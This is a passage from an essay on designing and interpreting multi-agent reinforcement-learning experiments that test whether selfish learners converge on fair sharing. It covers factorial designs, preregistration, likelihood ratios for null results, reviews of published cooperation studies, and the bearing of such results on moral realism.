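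Five features, each on or off, give 32 combinations (2⁵), and running each combination 20 times makes 640 runs. Each feature is on in 320 runs and off in the other 320. A feature's main effect is the average outcome with it on minus the average outcome with it off.

In the factorial plan, each of the 640 runs helps to estimate all five effects, so each main effect compares 320 runs with 320. Adding one feature at a time to a clean baseline would take only six combinations and 120 runs, but each comparison would have only 20 runs on either side. If results vary equally within every combination, the random error in each estimated effect would be four times as large as in the factorial plan. Matching the factorial plan's 320 runs on each side would take 1,920 runs.

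If 640 runs are too many, the researcher can still estimate the main effects with half the combinations, keeping the 16 in which zero, two or four features are on. Each feature is then on in eight combinations and off in eight, and within each group of eight, each of the other features is on in four. This leaves 320 runs and keeps the combination with every feature off, which is the test of untaught fairness.

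With the smaller plan, researchers cannot separate a feature's main effect from the interaction among the other four, or the interaction between two features from the interaction among the remaining three. Researchers who expect complicated interactions should run the full plan.

An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature depends on another. The table gives an invented example, showing the percentage of runs that end in an even split.

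| | Partner cannot refuse | Partner can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal no-deal payoffs | 5 | 10 |
| Equal no-deal payoffs | 5 | 85 |

From the top left, equal no-deal payoffs alone change nothing, and the power to refuse alone adds 5 points. A researcher who tried one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they add 80 points. The pattern is plausible because a no-deal payoff can't influence a partner that has no way to prevent a deal. The guilt penalty would probably interact with all the other features. Once it has made all the agents split evenly, the other features can't make the splits any more even, so averaging over runs with and without it would make their effects look about half as large.

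Köster and colleagues found interactions of this sort. The benefit of the extra taboo depended on the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. It was greatest with eight players and didn't rise steadily with group size. A study with only one group size could have given a misleading idea of how much arbitrary rules help.

They also treated each population as one data point, which is right because agents in the same run learn from one another. Twenty runs of 12 agents give 20 independent results, not 240. If the agents in a run all behaved alike, counting them separately would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about three and a half.

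A fair comparison must give every combination a proper chance to learn. Patterson and colleagues warn that settings tuned for a complete system may work badly once a component is removed. Agents with separate networks often learn more slowly than agents that share one, so stopping both after the same number of steps could mean comparing trained agents with half-trained ones. Weng and Lee's split into ten networks partly tested one feature, but cooperation started much lower, which made the result hard to interpret. Researchers could set a stopping rule in advance, such as training until each agent's own earnings level off.

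The combinations can all use the same randomly generated games. If game 17 is the same with and without visible earnings, the researcher can compare the two results directly, and chance differences between games cancel out. To make this possible, Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) for agents and environments. The seeds should match across combinations, but two agents in the same run must not share one.

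### Deciding before the results are in

All this leaves the researchers with many choices, and knowing the results can influence what they choose. For example, five possible fairness scores and three possible periods would give them 15 analyses to choose from. If each analysis had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and all were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54 per cent. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

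*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of how much the choice of measure matters. Using the same data and model specification, the paper compares two ways of predicting re-posts on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts could be almost 100 per cent accurate, because few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35 per cent of the variation.

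Preregistration is the usual remedy. Researchers file their hypotheses, design and analysis with a public time stamp before the experiment, follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes this practice for natural language processing (NLP). Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue in *Preregistering NLP research* for registered reports, in which reviewers also assess the plan.

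Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study in two stages, once before training and once before the final test. For a fairness experiment, the first stage would fix the kind of fairness, the score and the period it covers, the generator's ranges, and the rule for ending training. The second would fix which trained agents enter the final test and what each explanation predicts for the swap test and the unfamiliar games. The researchers could then look at how training went without being able to adjust the final test to suit the results.

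The plan should also cover how the researchers choose the learners' settings. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares searching through settings for a desired result to "p-hacking", in which researchers reanalyse the same data until something looks significant. The paper suggests registering the tuning procedure when the settings can't be known beforehand.

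Researchers disagree about whether preregistration suits computational work at all. One difficulty is that a simulation may take only an afternoon, so a team could run it privately, see the result and then register a prediction. A time stamp on the plan can't rule this out. A stronger safeguard would be to generate the final games from a random seed that doesn't exist when the team files its plan, such as the numbers from a later public lottery. An independent team could also run the final test.

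### Keeping the designers honest

People who build an environment usually adjust it many times before an experiment works. Patterson and colleagues point out that these adjustments can unintentionally favour a particular algorithm. In Mountain Car, a classic test in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, a later version ended each attempt after 200 steps, which made the problem easier for neural networks. Designers who hope to see fairness could likewise bias an environment towards it without meaning to, by lengthening the games or strengthening the punishment beam each time the agents turn out greedy.

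To prevent this, the people who build the games should not see the fairness scores. They need to know that the program runs and that agents learn to collect apples, but not how the apples were divided. Another team can calculate the scores after the builders have frozen the design.

Researchers should also keep a record of the designs they abandon. Suppose one design in ten produces equal shares through some quirk. A team that tries 20 designs has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. If it publishes only that one, readers will see a fair society and won't know about the other 19 designs. The published account should state how many designs the team tried, why it dropped each one it abandoned, and any fairness scores it calculated.

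Reporting only selected runs is just as misleading. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, on a simulated running task. The original work used five runs. When they used 30, performance was lower on average and varied more between runs. Adding an initial phase of random actions, which was in the code but not in the paper, brought the average close to the published one. They came closer to the narrow published spread only by picking the best five of their 30 runs, which they call bad practice. They don't claim to know that the original team did this.

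Choosing among games can have a similar effect. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of algorithms on 14 maps from the video game StarCraft. One algorithm was clearly the best across all 14, but its advantage in final performance over the nearest rival disappeared on a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps. A fairness study should therefore report results for every game its registered generator drew.

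### Borrowed statistics

Published standards for reinforcement learning are a good starting point for the analysis. Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. About 40 per cent of those from 2021 had no ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. Their protocol includes ten independent training runs, 95 per cent confidence intervals, ablations, and public data and code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) also recommends reporting intervals and effect sizes rather than simply whether a result is significant.

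These standards were written for other questions. The protocol by Gorsane and colleagues covers agents that share one reward, so it tracks a single total and does not measure how agents divide it. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) reports that ranking algorithms reliably can take hundreds to thousands of runs for each pairing of algorithm and environment. It favours experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves, and the factorial plan is one of these. Twenty runs per combination is only a convenient figure. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number from the risk of error a researcher will accept.

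Researchers should show the result of every run, because an average can hide differences between runs. If 85 of 100 runs settle on an offer of 0.5 and the other 15 on 0.3, the average offer is 0.47, which no pair of agents settled on.

The interquartile mean, a popular statistic, could hide the unfairness. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging, which makes it less sensitive to extreme runs. If one agent gets nothing in 4 of 20 runs, the interquartile mean discards all four because they have the lowest equality scores. Patterson and colleagues similarly criticise averages that leave out an algorithm's rare but severe failures, and they show how easily a small sample can miss them. If 5 per cent of runs go badly wrong, ten runs will include none of these about 60 per cent of the time, and 20 runs about 36 per cent.

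### How close existing work comes

No published study seems to meet the whole list, although a systematic search might find one. *Decoding fairness*, a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, meets much of it. Each agent had its own table with random starting values and learned only from its own payoffs. The team averaged most results over 100 runs and some over 500. They also varied the learning rate, the discount factor, and the low and high offers, and tried alternating, random and fixed roles.

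The 2024 study always set the middle offer at 0.5, so it had no swap test. The two agents always had the same learning rate and discount factor, and a refusal always left both with nothing. The study included no random agents for comparison and no test in which the responder lost its power to refuse. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues could supply the positive control but not the swap test. The swap test is probably the easiest missing piece to add, since the 2024 code is public and the test might need little more than changing the value of the middle offer.

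Köster and colleagues studied enforcement rather than fair division, but their experiment meets other requirements on the list. Their agents learned independently, and they included a condition with no taboos as a baseline. They also divided training into ten periods and corrected for the ten comparisons. In two of the periods in which the extra taboo raised group earnings, the increase still passed the stricter threshold.

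### What no design can remove

The experimenter still has to choose a reward, a world and a learner. An agent without a reward learns nothing, and rewarding each agent for the apples it gets already assumes that an apple belongs to one agent rather than to the group. A shared reward would avoid that assumption but build in concern for the group's total.

How often agents arrive at equal shares also depends on the range of games the designer chooses, and no range is neutral. When no-deal payoffs run from 0 to 4, selfish bargainers with the power to refuse split evenly in a fifth of the combinations. When the payoffs can only be 0 or 1, the same bargainers split evenly in half of the combinations.

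The learner matters as much as the game. Greater patience made fairness more common among the Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues and less common in the evolving populations of Mandal and colleagues. A neural network also has its own tendencies, since it learns some patterns more easily than others. Researchers can extend the claim to more cases by adding algorithms and generating a wider range of games, but they still choose which algorithms and games to include. Even a perfect result would show only that certain kinds of learners, rewarded for their own apples, shared equally across a certain range of games, including games where greed would have earned them more.

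## When does a result, positive or null, tell us something?

Suppose a team runs the experiment and the agents share equally. How much more confident we should be that capable learners converge on fairness depends on how likely the same result would have been if they don't. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule for using it is short:

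odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the hypothesis that capable learners converge on fairness starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true. In a confounded design, fairness might appear with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.85 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.12, so seeing fairness raises the 50 per cent only to 53. In a clean design, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.1, so the ratio is 7 and seeing fairness raises the 50 per cent to 88. Even if the hypothesis is true, agents are less likely to end up fair in the clean design, but their fairness has far fewer other explanations.

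Null results follow the same rule, using the probabilities of failure. If agents would fail with probability 0.8 when the hypothesis is true and 0.95 when it is false, a null result lowers a 50 per cent prior probability for the hypothesis only to 46 per cent. If the probabilities of failure are 0.1 and 0.9, it lowers the same prior to 10 per cent. The table shows the calculations for both possible results of each design.

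| Design | Chance of fairness if learners converge | Chance of fairness if they don't | Confidence after fairness | Confidence after a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Clean | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% | 25% |
| Insensitive | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% |
| Clean and sensitive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |

A design can be nearly useless if it gives one result and quite informative if it gives the other. Fairness in the confounded design means little, but a null there counts against the hypothesis as much as a null in the clean design, because the agents failed to become fair even though the confound favoured it. In practice, though, such a rare result often has a mundane cause, such as a software fault. If a fault makes one run in ten fail whether or not the hypothesis is true, a null lowers the probability of the hypothesis only from 50 per cent to 38.

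Repeating a confounded experiment helps less than it seems to. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would together raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 75 per cent. But ten experiments with the same shared network or the same menu of offers aren't independent, because if the menu produced the first result, it probably produced the other nine.

The controls help researchers roughly estimate the real probabilities. If agents with fairness built into their rewards pass the test only 70 per cent of the time, agents that discovered fairness by themselves are unlikely to do much better. The swap test and the negative controls help estimate the chance that agents appear fair without having discovered fairness. Neither estimate is exact, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a range of values.

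### Why the plain agents did badly with apples

Most published null results come from studies of cooperation, not fair division, and these studies were not designed to test whether learners discover fairness. Their results are still the closest thing to evidence that learners don't. The best known come from the games Cleanup and Harvest, where agents trained with A3C and rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves failed to cooperate.

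The obvious explanation is that selfish agents had no reason to cooperate, but another is that they never learned what their actions led to. In Harvest, apples regrow very slowly in a nearly bare patch. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 200 steps away is worth only 0.13 times as much as one picked now, and another agent may pick it first. Meanwhile the agent takes 200 other actions, and the learning algorithm has to determine which of them mattered, a problem called temporal credit assignment.

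Hughes and colleagues tested their inequity-averse agents with the envy or guilt penalty delivered late. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup. In Harvest, envious agents policed the others effectively only when the penalty coincided with the overpicking. Hughes and colleagues conclude, fairly cautiously, that inequity aversion works largely by giving agents an early signal about consequences that would otherwise come too late to learn from.

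For a test of untaught fairness, the delayed version amounts to a failed positive control. Its agents' rewards included a concern about unequal earnings, but this didn't help when the signal came late. The plain agents' own rewards for holding back or cleaning also came late, so we should expect them to fail whether or not capable learners converge on fairness. They might not have cooperated even if they had understood the consequences, because an agent that understood Cleanup perfectly might still leave the cleaning to others.

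Even a penalty that arrives on time can have little effect on behaviour, as guilt did in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues explain that Cleanup rewards taking an action, while Harvest requires agents to refrain from one. The guilt signal in Harvest is also noisy because it depends on the arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. A researcher who used only Harvest could therefore miss a preference that the agents had.

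### Selfish players who didn't find reciprocity

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) reported a null result in a much simpler setting. Two agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each scored 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, w for exploiting a cooperator and −1.5w for being exploited. The game ended after each round with probability 0.05, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. The agents remembered the previous round, which is enough for tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) or permanent retaliation. They even started as if both had just cooperated.

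In principle, cooperation was easily worthwhile. With w at 2, for example, a player facing permanent retaliation would earn 20 on average by cooperating throughout and only 2 by defecting at once. Yet the agents, which learned by policy gradient from their own rewards, cooperated reliably only when the reward for exploiting a cooperator was 0.5, less than the reward for cooperating, so that the game was not a true dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that people learn to cooperate in laboratory games with similar parameters.

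The problem starts early in training, when defecting earns more than cooperating. Suppose an untrained partner cooperates half the time, whatever happened in the last round. With w at 2, cooperating earns an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 per round, and defecting earns 0.5 × 2 = 1. Both agents learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate, and once both defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. The null result therefore shows how hard it is to reach reciprocity from a random start with this learning rule. It is weaker evidence about learners that explore more widely or meet other partners.

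Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained selfish agents in two richer games. In Coins, a player earns 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In their version of Pong, scoring earns 1 and costs the opponent 2. They trained agents 100 times on Coins and 18 times on Pong, and selfish training led to poor results in both. In Coins, two selfish agents averaged about 2 points each per game, compared with 68 for two agents trained on their joint reward.

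One hundred failures look like a lot of evidence, but these agents saw only the current state of the game and had no memory. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that agents without memory can't maintain cooperation in either game, because they can't tell whether their partner cooperated earlier. The selfish agents would have failed whether or not capable learners converge on fairness. The likelihood ratio is 1, and 50 per cent stays at 50. (Longer memory may also help. In their review, Zheng and colleagues describe a study that used reinforcement learning to discover a new reciprocal strategy based on the last two rounds.)

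A further experiment shows that the selfish learners could cooperate with the right partner, so two of them failed together partly because they were paired with each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a "teacher" that starts by cooperating, tracks how much its partner gains by defecting, and defects long enough to make this unprofitable. A partner that leaves the teacher's coins alone averages about 65 points per game, while one that grabs everything averages about 32. Selfish learners paired with this teacher learned to cooperate in Coins. When the teacher always cooperated, they learned to exploit it.

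### When the learning rates decide

A null result can also depend on a setting that seems unrelated to morality. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners that all played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raised the other player's by 1. Each learner had two adjustable probabilities, one of cooperating after its partner cooperated (which the paper calls reciprocity) and one of cooperating after its partner defected (forgiveness). At every step, each learner changed both probabilities in the direction that most rapidly raised its own payoff.

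When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Average payoffs were then close to the best the group could achieve. The game's payoffs and the learning rule were the same in both cases.

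If a partner's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by r, a player gives up c for each extra unit of cooperation and gets back b × r, where b is the benefit of receiving cooperation. Players therefore gain by cooperating more when r is above c/b, which is 0.5 here. In a random starting population, r averages zero, so players lose by cooperating and forgiveness collapses. Once forgiveness is close to zero, r is almost the same as reciprocity. If enough players still have high reciprocity at that point, players begin to gain by cooperating and the population recovers. Slow learners matter because they haven't yet had time to lose their reciprocity.

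A team that gave all its agents the same learning rate, as most would for convenience, could have run this simulation hundreds of times and reported that selfish learners never cooperate. The model is idealised, since each learner knows exactly which change would help it most, but it shows why many runs of one design shouldn't be treated as a general result.

### Varied partners

In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google reported cooperation in the kind of game where Lerer and Peysakhovich had found none. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* used agents with a longer memory and more varied partners. Each agent was a sequence model, a network that takes in the full history of the game so far, and was rewarded only for its own payoffs. Each game lasted 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 and mutual defection gave each 0, while a lone defector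 got 2 and its partner lost 1.

The learners played half their games against another learner and half against simple programmed players. Each programmed player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew all five at random between 0 and 1. The learners weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from how the partner played.

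Weis and colleagues tested two training methods: A2C, a standard policy gradient method related to A3C, and a new method in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and uses the predictions to improve its choices. With both, the learners came to cooperate with one another, on average over ten random starts. The learners ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the programmed players, and also when they kept those players but told each learner at the start whom it was facing.

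The agents came to cooperate by trying to exploit each other. Training with varied partners first teaches an agent to adapt within a game, since the best way to play depends on the partner. An agent that adapts can be exploited. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unequal terms, which they call extortion. When they then paired two agents that had learned to extort, each pressed the other to cooperate more, and both gradually did.

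Even this result did not always hold. Pairs of extorting agents trained with A2C moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random start. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also tried several A2C settings and reported the best-performing ones. This is normal practice for showing that cooperation is possible, but it would make it harder to say how often cooperation appears.

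The mix of partners is a design choice, and removing it reversed the result, but it seems a much milder choice than adding a fairness term. Randomly drawn players have no tendency to be kind, and defection is the best response to many of them. Animals and people also meet partners who behave in different ways, so a world with only two learners may be less natural.

The range of partners may still matter a great deal. The payoffs here have the same ratio of cost to benefit as those of Wolfe and Plotkin, so their condition can serve as a rough guide. Suppose each programmed player reacted only to its partner's last move, with one probability of cooperating after cooperation and another after defection. If the designer draws both probabilities between 0 and 1, one player in eight reciprocates strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If the designer draws them between 0.25 and 0.75, no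 player does, because the two probabilities can never differ by more than 0.5. This narrower pool is still varied, but always defecting would be the best reply to every player in it, so learners would have no reason to adapt. The actual programmed players were more complicated, and nobody seems to have tried the narrower pool. Varying the range would be a good test of how much the result depends on it.

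It is also doubtful that these agents discovered fairness. They cooperated because each could put pressure on the other, and the game gave both the same payoffs. The separate extortion tests suggest that this pressure can be unequal. An A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen partner, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while an agent trained with the new method earned about 0.9 against its own frozen partner. Pairing agents of different strength in a game with many possible divisions would show whether they would still end up with equal shares.

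The same selfish learners cooperated or defected depending on whom they had met and what they knew about their partners. So when an older study used two learners that only ever met each other, we would expect a null result even if learners with wider experience usually cooperate.

### What an informative null needs

The agents must first be able to solve comparable problems that involve nobody else. An agent alone in Harvest has no one to treat unfairly, but it should learn not to strip the orchard. If it can't, a group may fail to show restraint because its members can't learn that picking too much now leaves less to eat later. An agent alone in Cleanup should likewise learn to clean before it eats. In the ultimatum game, a proposer should learn to raise its offers to a programmed responder that refuses low ones.

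Agents' ability to coordinate needs a separate check. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), 90 per cent of the baseline runs of a repeated stag hunt settled on the worse outcome, in which both players hunt hare rather than stag. Selfishness doesn't explain this failure, because both players would do better if they both hunted stag. Agents that can't settle on the better outcome when their interests agree will probably also struggle when their interests conflict.

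The experiment must also pass its positive control under the same conditions as the main test. If agents with a guilt penalty share equally only when the penalty is immediate, a null result from agents whose incentive to share comes much later isn't informative.

For a result to be informative, agents must be able to learn fair play. They need enough memory to recognise how a partner has treated them, and a path from random behaviour to fair behaviour that doesn't require a long series of lucky accidents. The memoryless players in Coins and Pong had no such path. A sensible check is to start some agents with a fair policy and see whether they keep it. If they keep it but agents that start at random never reach it, the obstacle is probably finding fairness. If they abandon it, fair play may reduce their reward too much.

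Learners that maximise their own rewards will normally stop sharing if it always lowers those rewards, so a null result is nearly guaranteed in games where it does. The informative null results come from games in which fair play does about as well as the alternatives but isn't the only sensible choice.

Whether fair conduct succeeds can depend on the other players. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied language models in a collective-risk dilemma, where players contribute to a shared target and risk losing what they have kept if the group misses it. A model that contributed exactly its fair share did badly in mixed groups, because one late shortfall by another player could make the group miss the target. The study also modelled which kinds of player would spread. In a single group of six, selection could favour the lowest contributor, but with 30 players in randomly mixed groups,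 it favoured the fair-share model when the risk was moderate or high. The paper also cautions that a cooperative act may be a default response to the prompt rather than a stable preference, so evaluators should vary both the incentives and the partners.

Finally, the experiment needs enough runs. If a design produces fairness in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.05. After 60 runs without a fair outcome, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the design produces fairness in at most about 5 per cent of runs. After only ten such runs, the limit would be 26 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 300 runs.

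These limits assume that the measure always detects fairness. If it detects only half of the fair outcomes in the positive control, the limit after 60 runs without a detection rises from about 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. More importantly, the limit applies only to the design the team ran. We learn almost nothing about varied learning rates from 60 runs with equal ones. A team could instead draw a new game and new settings for each of the 60 runs. The 5 per cent limit would then apply to the average rate of fair outcomes across that range, which is usually closer to what people want to know, although a few designs could still produce fairness every time.

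### How realists and anti-realists would read the results

If the experiment succeeded in every respect, it would be strong evidence that capable learners converge on fairness. Inferring moral facts from that convergence requires a further step, which philosophers dispute.

*Evolution and Moral Realism* (Sterelny and Fraser, 2017) offers the kind of realism that fits a success most easily. Sterelny and Fraser argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. They depend on what we are like and how we live together, but nobody's opinion makes them true. On this view, moral thinking evolved partly to track such facts, and agents that discovered fairness would have found some of the same facts by another route. Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication, because in their view moral thinking also developed for other purposes, including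 simple coordination, where any shared convention would do.

An anti-realist can accept all these facts about cooperation and deny that they are moral. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and that realists can't explain how this influence relates to independent truths. If they say there is no relation, most of our value judgements are probably wrong. If they say selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, they are making a scientific claim, and she argues that it is a poor one. Street writes about people, but her argument extends naturally to trained agents. The rewards the agents received in training explain their behaviour without any independent truth about fairness.

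Street also describes what would have counted against her premise. If people everywhere firmly believed that altruism was a reason to punish someone, or that they should harm those who had treated them well, this would be powerful evidence that selection had not shaped their values much. The corresponding result here would be agents that keep sharing, even after long training, when greed would earn them more reward. Reward would then be a poor explanation for the sharing, but experimenters would still need to rule out a habit carried over from games that rewarded sharing.

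Some realists can't easily count even an unconfounded positive result as support for their view. According to Street, non-naturalists hold that facts about value are not reducible to natural facts and play no part in causal explanations. If so, such facts can't have caused a small network to divide apples equally. A non-naturalist might reply that people can recognise moral truths through rational reflection, but these agents don't reflect.

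A null result free of confounds leaves similar room for disagreement. Sterelny and Fraser think the best norms for a group depend on its size, diversity and way of life, so they could say that fairness wasn't among the best norms for these agents. Anti-realists who regard fairness as a human habit would have expected the null, but anti-realists who think fairness is useful to almost anyone would be as surprised as many realists.

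How much a result affects the philosophical question therefore depends on how far the two sides' predictions differ. Suppose realists give convergence a probability of 0.6 and anti-realists give it 0.5. In the clean design from the start of this section, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, a success would raise the probability of realism from 50 per cent to only 53. In the more sensitive design, a null result would lower it only to 46. If realists had instead given convergence 0.9 and anti-realists 0.3, the success would raise the probability of realism to 70 per cent and the null result would lower it to 21.

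Few philosophers have made numerical predictions like these. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay about whether human moral views would converge after enough argument, criticizes realists who rely on convergence for rarely making explicit predictions. It also points out that realists and anti-realists can agree about what will happen and still disagree about moral truth. An anti-realist may expect everyone to reach the same ideals, and a realist may expect permanent disagreement while holding that one side is right.

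Each side therefore needs to decide before the experiment which replies it will allow itself.

| Reply | Who might give it | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The learners were too simple | Realist, after a null | Which tests of competence are enough |
| Their way of life was too unlike ours | Realist, after a null | Which games are similar enough to count |
| They learned only that sharing pays | Anti-realist, after a success | Whether sharing at a lasting cost would count |
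| The designers still built fairness in | Anti-realist, after a success | Which controls and swap tests would be sufficient |

All four replies could be correct, and a team can test each one if it knows about them in time. A realist who believes that fairness is a moral truth whether or not any learner finds it should also say so in advance, because neither a positive nor a null result would count against that view.
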